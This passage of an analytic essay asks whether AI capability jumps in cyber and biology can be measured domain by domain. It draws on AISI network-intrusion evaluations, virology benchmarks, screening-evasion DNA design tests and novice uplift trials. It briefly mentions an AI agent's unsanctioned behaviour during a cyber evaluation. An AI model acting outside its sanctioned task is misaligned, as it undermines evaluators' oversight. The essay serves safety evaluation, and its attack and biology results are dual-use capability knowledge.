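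GPT-5.5 is a better example of a small general step hiding a larger cyber gain. Its general score was 158.7, only 2.2 points above that of GPT-5.4 seven weeks earlier. The normal rate of progress would have produced about 1.9 points, so the increase would not have looked unusual under a limit on general steps. GPT-5.5 was slightly below the industry's general trend but about 3 months ahead on the Cyber ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power on each answer, scored 161.7 and was slightly above the general trend.

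The lead is modest, however, and could be as short as a month. GPT-5.4 may also have been ahead of trend in cyber already, so the lead doesn't measure the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 shows that cyber and general ability can differ by a few months' progress, but a domain limit is mainly meant to catch a much larger gap.

Anthropic's summer models look more like Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, while its ability to do AI research was on the expected trend. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of complete attacks, Opus 4.8 finished 16.6% of its runs and Mythos 5 finished 36.7%. But the gap in general ability was not small either. Claude Fable 5, the public model that Anthropic launched alongside Mythos 5, scored 162.5 on Epoch's index, 4.8 points above Opus 4.8. A gain of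 that size normally takes about four months, and the two models were released 12 days apart.

### The UK institute's hardest network

The year's most dramatic cyber result came on December 1, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network, much better protected than The Last Ones. AISI's earlier networks contained a deliberately planted weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy did not.

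Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". These were the results:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
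| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure problem unrelated to the model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models.

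AISI gave the models a goal and administrative control of the company's research systems, but no other guidance. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. This seems more like a general gain in problem solving than memorized hacking tricks, though it could be both.

The conditions favored the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

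- AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks.
- The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- Some of the security features built into Windows were off because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onward.
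- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The network was also small and, unlike most companies' networks, had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old machines. Cloud services and old machines would give an attacker more places to look, while defenders who noticed the attack could stop it. Better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could also have improved the results. So we can't tell from this test how often Astra would succeed against a real company that was trying to stop it.

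These conditions matter less for comparing the models, because Sol faced the same network and failed every time. Something important had therefore changed between July, when OpenAI released Sol, and September.

### How a pass-or-fail test can exaggerate a step

A small gain in ability can take a model from failing every run of Zero Energy to passing every run, because the test has one goal and a run either reaches it or doesn't. On a benchmark with hundreds of tasks of varying difficulty, a slightly better model solves a few more tasks and its score rises slightly. When every run faces the same obstacles, models that can't quite overcome the hardest one all score zero, and models that can just overcome it may score close to 100%. In terms of Epoch's S-shaped curves, the test has a very steep slope.

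A limit on time or money has the same effect. Suppose testers stop every run after 60 hours. A model that usually needs 43 hours will nearly always pass, and one that usually needs 90 will nearly always fail, although the first is only about twice as fast. With unlimited time, both might pass.

Once models pass the test, the pass rate can't show further improvement. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost well under half as much.

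Tests with many tasks give a better idea of the step from Sol to Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on CyScenarioBench and on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. OpenAI's own results for Astra on two exploitation benchmarks appear in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary from an Italian consultancy, and Xiaomi's report has Sol's scores on the same benchmarks. All the figures are percentages:

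| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 0 | 100 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14 | 63 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15 | 30 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17 | 39 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27 | 59 |
| ExploitBench | 78.5 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3 | 42.4 |

The same two models are 100 points apart on one test, 12 on another and tied on a third. Zero Energy alone would suggest a transformation in hacking ability, while the elite challenges would suggest no change. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench means the test is saturated. When OpenAI rebuilt it with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39%.

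Epoch's formula gives a rough way to turn such scores into capability points:

gain in capability = (ln of new odds − ln of old odds) / slope

where the odds are the score divided by one minus the score. On CyScenarioBench, the odds went from 0.37 to 1.44, and the difference between their logarithms is 1.36. If the test had the same slope as the ARC-AGI puzzles, 0.21, the gain would be about 6.5 points. For the three easier levels of FrontierCyber, the same sum gives 11, 4 and 5 points.

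Those slopes are a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them very much. Astra came out eight weeks after Sol, and at the usual general rate of 14 points a year a model gains about 2 points in that time. For the CyScenarioBench result to be an ordinary 2-point gain, the test would need a slope of about 0.6, three times as steep as ARC-AGI's. So Astra's step in cyber was probably well above average, though much smaller than Zero Energy makes it look. (For Zero Energy itself the formula gives no answer, since scores of 0% and 100% correspond to infinitely different abilities.)

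### Whether Astra's general step was small

Sol scores 161.1 on Epoch's index of general ability (ECI), with a 90% interval of 158.7 to 164.4. That table predates Astra's release, and neither Astra model has a published ECI score to compare with Sol's. The other evidence on Astra's general ability is incomplete, and some of it conflicts.

Some evidence suggests that Astra was a large general step. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports perfect scores on three of the hardest AI benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that would each take most mathematicians several weeks. OpenAI also described Astra as state of the art in coding, browsing the web and using a computer. If these gains are typical, Astra improved sharply in many fields at once, as Mythos Preview did.

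noze reads the results differently. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Astra with tools came last among the models it was up against, and it was third on an index of coding agents. The consultancy thinks offensive security is the area where Astra really pulls away. That would be close to the pattern that supporters of domain limits describe, with middling general results and a leap in hacking.

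These rankings are a poor measure of how much Astra improved on Sol, though, because they compare Astra with other companies' models. A model can improve a great deal on its predecessor and still come last among strong rivals. The perfect scores are also hard to use for measuring improvement, because those tests are now saturated. Hacking was not the only skill that improved, since Astra also plainly got better at mathematics.

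An ECI score for Astra would help answer this question. Normal progress from Sol would put Astra at about 163. If it scored close to that, its cyber gain of several points would be the best example so far of a step that a general measure missed. If it scored 168 or 170, a general limit would have caught the step, as it would have caught Mythos Preview. But the interval for Sol's score is nearly 6 points wide, so a published score for Astra might not clearly separate the two cases.

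## Has biological ability outrun general ability?

Testers can check a model's cyber ability by having it try to break into a simulated network, but they won't build a pathogen to find out whether a model's plan works. For biology, they instead measure how well a model answers questions about laboratory work, how well it designs biological sequences on a computer, and how much it helps people with real experiments. A model can get much better at one of these without improving at the others.

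Anthropic tested Mythos Preview against two threat models, which match the two chemical and biological thresholds in its policy. CB-1 covers helping people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers helping teams with expert backing to create new ones. Anthropic wasn't sure whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1 but applied the safeguards anyway, and judged that it fell short of CB-2. The CB-1 tests mostly reward command of published knowledge, while CB-2 depends more on originality and judgment.

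### Questions about laboratory work

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Virologists wrote its questions, which are mostly about experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes all the true ones and no others, so guessing works about 1 time in 16 at best. Experts scored about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to use anything except AI and their colleagues.

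*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model in 2025 beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialties. Models now commonly beat experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models, and a score of 52% only tied for third. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models beat the expert score of 31%, scoring 48% to 61%.

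AISI saw the same thing on its own tests. In its December 2025 trends report, it says a model first matched its experts on open-ended questions in 2024. By the time of the report, the best models were up to 60% above that baseline, and up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting experiments. The experts' own scores were fairly low, at 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

Whether models were "better than experts" in the summer of 2025 depended on the test. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all the models OpenAI compared that August beat the average person on 350 virology questions but fell short of the median expert on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols.

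### Virology scores beside general scores

Anthropic has given the VCT to one model after another, which makes it the best available series for comparing steps. Here are the scores from its system cards next to Epoch AI's general index:

| Model | VCT | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | 155.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.57 | 160 to 163 (rough estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 155.9 |
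| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | 157.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 162.5 |

(The ECI score in the last row is for Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model.)

The models with high general scores have high virology scores too. We can use Epoch's formula again to compare the sizes of the steps. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the log odds on the VCT rose by 0.37. That would be a gain of 1.7 points on the public scale if the VCT were as steep as the ARC-AGI puzzles (a slope of 0.21), or 4.6 points if it were as flat as WeirdML (a slope of 0.08). The general step was between 5 and 8 points, so knowledge of virology probably rose no faster than general ability, and perhaps more slowly. In cyber, the same model's ability rose faster than its general ability.

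The step from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 is similar. The log odds rose by 0.36 while the general score rose by 4.8 points, and that log odds gain is ordinary for a test about as flat as WeirdML.

Small differences on this test mean very little. In September Anthropic updated how it runs the VCT, and Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59 while Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55. On the older version, Opus 5 seemed unusually skilled in virology, since Anthropic says it is no more capable overall than Fable 5. On the newer version, it scored below Mythos 5. At a slope of 0.08, a shift of 0.04 corresponds to about 2 ECI points, or seven weeks of general progress. A jump of 10 ECI points would be hard to miss, though, because it would raise a model's score from 0.48 to about 0.67, higher than any of these models has scored.

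There is a less comforting explanation, which is that the test may be nearly saturated and could miss a real jump. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated version, slightly below Mythos 5. Yet in the figures Kaplan published, Fable 5.1 was 4.7 AECI points above Fable 5. If Mythos 5.1 shares a model with Fable 5.1, general ability rose by about a third of a year's progress while the virology score stood still. (The general gain is itself uncertain. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the AECI, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0.)

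Scores have also flattened on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, in which a model plans a complex process from start to finish. On the first task, the scores were 0.79 for Opus 4.6, 0.81 for Mythos Preview, 0.77 for Mythos 5 and 0.81 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes Mythos 5's lower score to its shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn marks.

### Design tasks on a computer

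To test design ability, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In one task, the model gets a small set of RNA sequences, each with a measurement of how well it performs an unnamed function. The model must predict the measurements for other sequences, then design new ones that perform better. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours, and each model made eight attempts with a two-hour budget. The data are unpublished, so no model could have seen the answers in training.

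Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was in the top quarter of the human range on both parts, and above the 90th percentile on prediction. It calls this a moderate improvement on Opus 4.6. The general score rose by about 8 AECI points between the same two models. On average, Mythos 5 was about as good at design as Mythos Preview, although one of its attempts beat the best human design. One attempt by Mythos 5.1 beat the top person at prediction.

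Other design scores fell. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on SecureBio's test of whether a model can design DNA that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. Mythos 5 met all the criteria for 2 of 10 pathogens, and Mythos 5.1 for 1. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a passing design would work biologically.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that AI agents beat the median expert on DNA design, screening evasion and laboratory automation tasks. But the published scores don't show design ability growing faster than general ability.

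### Models trained on biological sequences

Some of the most useful design tools are specialized models rather than general language models. A protein language model, for example, learns from protein sequences much as a text model learns from sentences. It cannot take a programming test or answer a history question, so it has no ECI score, and pretraining loss on a company's code does not measure its ability. A large advance in these models would not show up in either aggregate measure or in the results of a virology quiz.

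Specialized biological models still matter for capability gains in general models, because a general model can use them. In Dyno's other task, Claude models had to predict which of 1,000 modified versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. In some attempts they could use ESM-2, a pretrained protein model, and in others they had only their own reasoning. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 did better than a plain use of ESM-2.

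The models differed most when Anthropic gave them potentially misleading training data from a different variety of the virus. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse with the data than without it, as did Mythos Preview to a lesser extent. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did about as well with the data as without it, and interprets this as a sign of better scientific judgment. Knowing when to distrust data is a fairly general skill, so a general index may reflect some of this improvement.

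But a general model's design ability could also jump if somebody released a better sequence tool, even if the model and its score stayed the same. A limit on capability gains from one language model to the next would not cover that jump unless developers tested each model with the best available tools and repeated the tests when the tools improved.

Controls on biological tools may offer only limited protection. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not last if someone later fine-tuned the model. It also tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information, an ability that would weaken any control on access.

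### Help for people doing experiments

Two early trials tested planning rather than laboratory work, and both found little benefit from AI help. The same review describes one by OpenAI with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. The other, by RAND, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI help.

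In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, without the safety filters. For eight weeks, the participants worked without coaching on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

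Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

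Models of the same period helped far more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 and raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for those without it and 22% for experts.

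The two trials used mostly the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so differences in model ability can't explain much of the gap. Although the participants and tasks differed, the contrast is good evidence that the same model can help a lot with written biology but only a little with lab work. Anyone setting a single limit for "biology" would have to choose which of these to measure.

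### Do written tests overstate practical help?

Hong and colleagues think benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps novices. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, which novices often can't do. Many laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

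Defenders of the tests can draw some of their replies from the trial itself. Far fewer people finished than expected, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, which suggests its members got further even when they didn't finish.

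Another reply is that the novices used the models badly. Four in ten never uploaded a picture. In Zhang's trial, models working alone often beat people working with them, for example scoring 61% against 42% on a set of general biology questions. The models could therefore become more helpful as people learn to use them, even without a new release. The models are also old. Fable 5 scores about 15 points above o3 on Epoch's index, which is roughly a year of progress.

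AISI's results are more worrying than Hong's. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and AISI checked feasibility in a laboratory. AISI also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying one out, and we can't tell from the second finding how many novices would have succeeded without AI.

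The objection seems right about how much models helped in mid-2025. It matters less for a step limit, which depends on changes rather than levels. A written test that exaggerates practical help could still be a usable gauge if test scores and practical help rise together. Checking that would require a second trial like Hong's with a newer model, and the first trial was too imprecise for the comparison to reveal anything but a very large change.

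### Successive models and expert users

Anthropic's trial of written virology protocols compares people who used successive models. PhD biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol, and graders checked it for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Participants averaged 5.6 failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The groups had only 10 to 12 people each, and the worse result with Opus 4.6 is probably due to chance. The improvement with Mythos Preview coincided with a sharp rise in general ability.

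The average number of failures can hide how close people are to a working protocol. If the 18 failures were independent and equally likely, which they surely aren't, someone who averages 6.6 failures would avoid all of them about 0.03% of the time. The chance is 0.7% at an average of 4.3 and 15% at 1.8, an average that Anthropic would consider notable. Biology therefore has the same long-chain problem as cyber attacks, though people would still have to carry out the plans.

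The closest thing to a hidden jump came with Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic saw "significant capability gains" over Mythos Preview across its chemical and biological tests and placed the model near the border of CB-2. But Mythos 5's general score was only "modestly above" Mythos Preview's. Both models were about equally far above Anthropic's older trend line, so the general score probably rose by a little over 2 points, the amount that line rises in two months.

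The strongest evidence was an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Experts who tried to misuse the model also called it the strongest they had evaluated.

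But every team in the exercise had Mythos 5. Without comparison teams using Mythos Preview or no AI, we can't tell how much of the result was new. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The VCT score and the average RNA design score also barely changed between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Anthropic's experts may well have noticed a real gain in judgment that the automated tests missed, but the evidence is too weak to call it a demonstrated leap.

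So no published model upgrade clearly shows a large jump in biological ability alongside a small rise in the general score, but the evidence is too thin to rule one out. A proper comparison would give the old and new models to similar groups of people at the same time, use automated tests that are still hard for the best models, and report both models' general scores on the same scale. Scores from different companies are little help because the companies run the tests differently. For example, the average person scores 40% on OpenAI's set of virology questions, while Anthropic's experts score 22% on the VCT.

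Outside testers will struggle to fill the gap, because the safeguards that block public access to dangerous biology also prevent the public from measuring the model's ability in it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks. Its safeguards also flagged science questions as cyber or biology and passed them to the older Opus 4.8 partway through, so some of the results came from a mixture of the two models.

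## Can steps be measured domain by domain?

A 3-point limit on each hazardous domain works only if testers can tell a 3-point gain from a gain of 1 or 10. They may not be able to in biology, where a small change in how Anthropic ran its virology test moved scores as much as seven weeks of general progress might. Cyber tests are better, but they have other problems.

### Is a point worth the same everywhere?

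Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no scale of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does, where going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 30 to 40. A higher score usually means a better model, so we can mostly trust the order of the models, but not the size of the gaps between them. A rule that allows 5 points in cyber and 5 in biology seems to assume that the units are equal.

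A change in raw score is the simplest measure of a step, but its importance depends on the domain and the starting score. For an autopilot, eliminating the last fraction of a percent of errors may matter more than all the earlier progress. A model that makes scientific breakthroughs in 1% of its attempts might already transform a field, and a higher success rate would add much less.

Time horizons look more promising because they use the same unit in every domain. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The step between those two models is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5 when measured in minutes, but it is only 1.3 doublings. Lewis finds the measure in minutes implausible but thinks the choice between minutes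 and doublings is partly a matter of taste.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar problem, because its S-shaped formula determines how far apart two models are. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark scores about equally well (R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the S-curve) but would space the models differently. Lewis grants that the overall picture would hardly change. But the relative size of small gaps, such as the one between Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1, could change, and a step limit applies to such small gaps.

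Domain scores have a further problem, because Epoch AI scales all of them to rise at the general pace. Five points in cyber therefore means a quarter of the cyber progress between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, however large that progress was. Suppose the harm an attacker could do grew tenfold between those models in cyber but only doubled in biology. If harm grows by the same proportion with each point, 5 points would multiply it by 1.8 in cyber and by 1.2 in biology. (Those figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Epoch's domain scores cover software engineering, math and cyber, so a biology limit would also need a new index.)

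Lewis's argument rules out using one number for every domain on the assumption that it means equal danger in each. It is a weaker objection to a limit within one domain. He accepts that people can often put gaps in rough order even when they can't measure them. For example, they can judge that the difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is larger than the difference between the United States and Iceland. A step limit could rely on such judgments by requiring extra tests whenever a step looks clearly larger than the ones developers have already handled.

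His practical advice is to "deflate to specifics", meaning to replace talk about ability with concrete measures. In cyber, a developer could track the cost of completing a given attack. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest simulated network, fell 61%, from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. That drop would have triggered a rule requiring new tests whenever the cost fell by more than half. The rule would not have worked for the previous step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, because GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, leaving no earlier cost to compare. In biology, a developer could count the critical failures in a written protocol.

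Measuring steps in months ahead of trend is riskier, because the trend itself changes. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. A model that doubled the time horizon in 3 months would be 5 months ahead of the first trend but less than 2 months ahead of the second. A limit in months ahead of trend would therefore get looser as progress sped up, so fixing the limit in points, dollars or hours is safer.

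### Running out of hard tests

In the spring of 2026, saturated tests helped make GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look equally good at hacking. Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on both Cybench and CyberGym. Epoch AI could see the gap between the two models only after harder tests appeared, mainly ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Under the index's formula, a test quickly becomes less useful for measuring gains as scores approach the maximum. If Cybench had a slope of 0.21, the same as the ARC-AGI puzzles, going from 20 to 21 of its 40 tasks solved would indicate a gain of about half a point, while going from 38 to 39 would indicate a gain of 3.4 points. Luck on a single task near the top could therefore make a model appear to exceed a 3-point limit. Once a model solved all 40 tasks, the test could not measure any further gain.

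A test can also saturate well below 100%. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks describe the flaw too vaguely, so it treats 95% as the maximum and suspects that even this is too high. In ExploitGym, models must take control of a program through each of 898 flaws, but the test's creators think only 60–70% of the flaws allow that. Epoch puts the maximum at 65%, so a model that scores 60% has almost no room left to improve, even though 40% of the tasks remain unsolved.

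Harder tests don't stay useful for long either. By September Astra had saturated ExploitBench, one of the tests that had revealed the gap in the spring. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time they tried. OpenAI released Sol in July, Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a network that takes five months to build can be two models out of date when it is ready.

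Replacing old tests can also change what an index measures. Lewis points out that adding many hard coding tests to a general index gives coding more weight, so a model strong at coding rises partly because the measure has changed. He estimates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. A similar shift could happen within the cyber domain if most of the new tests were about building attacks. To measure a step, testers should therefore give the old and new models the same tests, including any new ones.

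The safest rule for a step limit is to treat a domain's limit as exceeded whenever its tests are too saturated to measure further gains. Otherwise a company could meet its cyber limit by continuing to use an old test.

### Error and false alarms

Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend in cyber, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. An interval of that kind normally covers about 1.64 standard errors on either side, so

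standard error = (13 − 3) / (2 × 1.64) = about 3 months

At 14 points a year, that is about 3.5 points. (The interval is lopsided, so this is only a rough figure.) The interval for GPT-5.5, 1 to 5 months, gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the models is

√(3.5² + 1.4²) = about 3.8 points

With an error of that size, a new model that hadn't improved at all would appear to break a 3-point limit about one time in five.

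The error is large because different tests give different estimates of a model's ability. Epoch AI calculates its intervals by repeatedly drawing at random from a model's results in the domain, so each draw leaves out some tests and counts others more than once. It re-estimates the score after each draw, up to 10,000 times for most domains and 2,000 for cyber, and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the estimates. When a model has few results, its score can vary widely between draws, and Epoch requires as few as two benchmarks for a domain score.

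Having many domains makes false alarms more common. Suppose a developer checks ten domains, and each check has a 5% chance of flagging a model that made only ordinary progress. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

To bring that down to 5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. (Errors in related domains probably go together to some extent, so the real figure for ten domains would be somewhat below 40%.)

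A stricter false-alarm rate makes real jumps easier to miss. Suppose an ordinary step is 2 points and the standard error of a measured step is 3. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the developer would set the limit at about 7 points, and the check would detect 85% of true 10-point jumps. To keep it at 0.5%, the developer would have to set the limit at about 9.7 points, and the check would detect only 54% of them.

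One solution is to reduce the measurement error. Halving it would let the stricter check detect nearly all 10-point jumps, but would take about four times as many independent results. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough, which should reduce the amount of testing needed. More runs on the same tests reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help if the tests are a poor sample of what attackers do.

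The other solution is to test in two stages. The developer runs the looser check in every domain, then runs a separate, more precise test only in the domains that the first check flags. If the second test also has a 5% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of those of the first, an ordinary model has a 0.25% chance of failing both tests in any one domain and about a 2.5% chance of failing both in at least one of ten domains. The developer would still detect about 85% of 10-point jumps, because a second test with half the error would confirm nearly every jump the first flagged. This fits the purpose of a step limit, which is to decide where to look more closely.

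### Early and late versions of one model

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete the attack, which helps explain headlines like The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

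But those results came from an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI also tested a newer version, the one Anthropic gave its partners on April 7. That version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial control system. The Decoder reports that the early version had failed to solve it. The increase from 3 successes to 6 is not strong evidence by itself, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But Epoch AI, which combines many tests, also places the newer version well above the early one in cyber.

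A company could therefore test one version of a model, find an ordinary step, and release a better version under the same name. It would have complied with the step limit even though no one had measured the whole step. To prevent this, testers have to check the version that people will use, as well as earlier versions if the danger could begin during training. Early checks of Astra were useful because preliminary results led OpenAI to tighten its controls about four weeks before the release.

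The measured step also depends on the computing budget. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt at The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber were still improving steeply past 1 million tokens. A small budget would therefore make the step from an old model to a new one look smaller than it is. Both models need the same budget, and it has to be large enough for the better model to show what it can do, ideally as large as a determined attacker could afford.

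### What the tests cost

An existing cyber test is cheap to run. At the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs against Zero Energy cost about $2,000, and GPT-6 Astra's eleven cost about $4,700. Constantin reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from November 10 to 13. A developer could run a test like that several times while training one model.

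Most of the effort goes into preparation. AISI built Zero Energy with an outside security firm, SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Tests that compare models with people also need human baselines. If a suite has 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours, and two specialists attempt each one, the baselines take 3,200 hours. Safely testing a model that is good at hacking takes work too. AISI reported unsanctioned behavior by an AI agent during a routine cyber evaluation, and in October it described changes to make its testing environment more secure.

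Laboratory trials are much slower. The trial with 153 novices took eight weeks of lab work, about as long as the gap between Sol and Astra. Recruiting people, checking samples and analyzing the results take more time. If every new model had to go through such a trial before release, the trials would determine the pace of AI progress. Some people would welcome that, but it goes far beyond what most supporters of step limits ask for.

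Small trials with people are a middle option. In Anthropic's protocol trials, 10 to 12 biologists per model each worked for 16 hours, which a company could fit into a few weeks. But groups this small can detect only large changes, and the trials test planning rather than lab work. Developers will probably have to use written tests for most models and save trials with people for large steps.

### How finely to divide a domain

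A domain score is also an average, so it can hide a jump just as a general score can. Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting known flaws, but its lead at finding flaws was uncertain. Irregular found another uneven step from Sol to Astra on its short, self-contained tasks. Success rose from 85% to 100% on researching and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion (avoiding detection).

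An average is especially misleading when an attack needs every skill being averaged. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw 90% of the time, exploits it 20% of the time and avoids detection 90% of the time. The average is 67%, but if the three are independent, a full attack succeeds only 16% of the time. If only exploitation improves, to 80%, the average rises to 87% and the full attack's success rate quadruples to 65%. The same improvement would matter much less if the model were bad at avoiding detection.

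Dividing cyber into smaller domains would reveal more of these jumps, but it would make each score less reliable. If a developer splits the tests into four equal groups, each group has a quarter of the results and about twice the standard error. The developer also has four times as many scores to check, so false alarms become more common. With enough splitting, each narrow skill would have only one or two tests, too few to tell a jump from luck.

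It makes more sense to set the limit on complete attacks, such as breaking into a whole simulated network, and use the narrower tests to explain the results. Complete attacks come closest to the harm people worry about, and a model's weakest skill limits its success at them. The narrower tests show how close a failing model is to succeeding. If a model can do everything except evade detection, a small gain in evasion may be enough to make it dangerous, so the developer should test more often.

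Developers should also be careful about what they put into a domain score. In Microsoft's CTI-REALM, one of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI, models write rules that detect attacks. A large improvement at this task would raise a model's cyber score but mainly help defenders. Including the task makes sense in an index of cyber skill, but less sense in a score used to limit danger.

Biology capabilities divide naturally into answering written questions, designing sequences and helping people in a laboratory. Laboratory help probably adds most to the danger, but it takes the longest to measure. The first check on a biology limit may therefore have to be a written test, even though written tests overstate how much a model helps novices.

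### Dangers that nobody has listed

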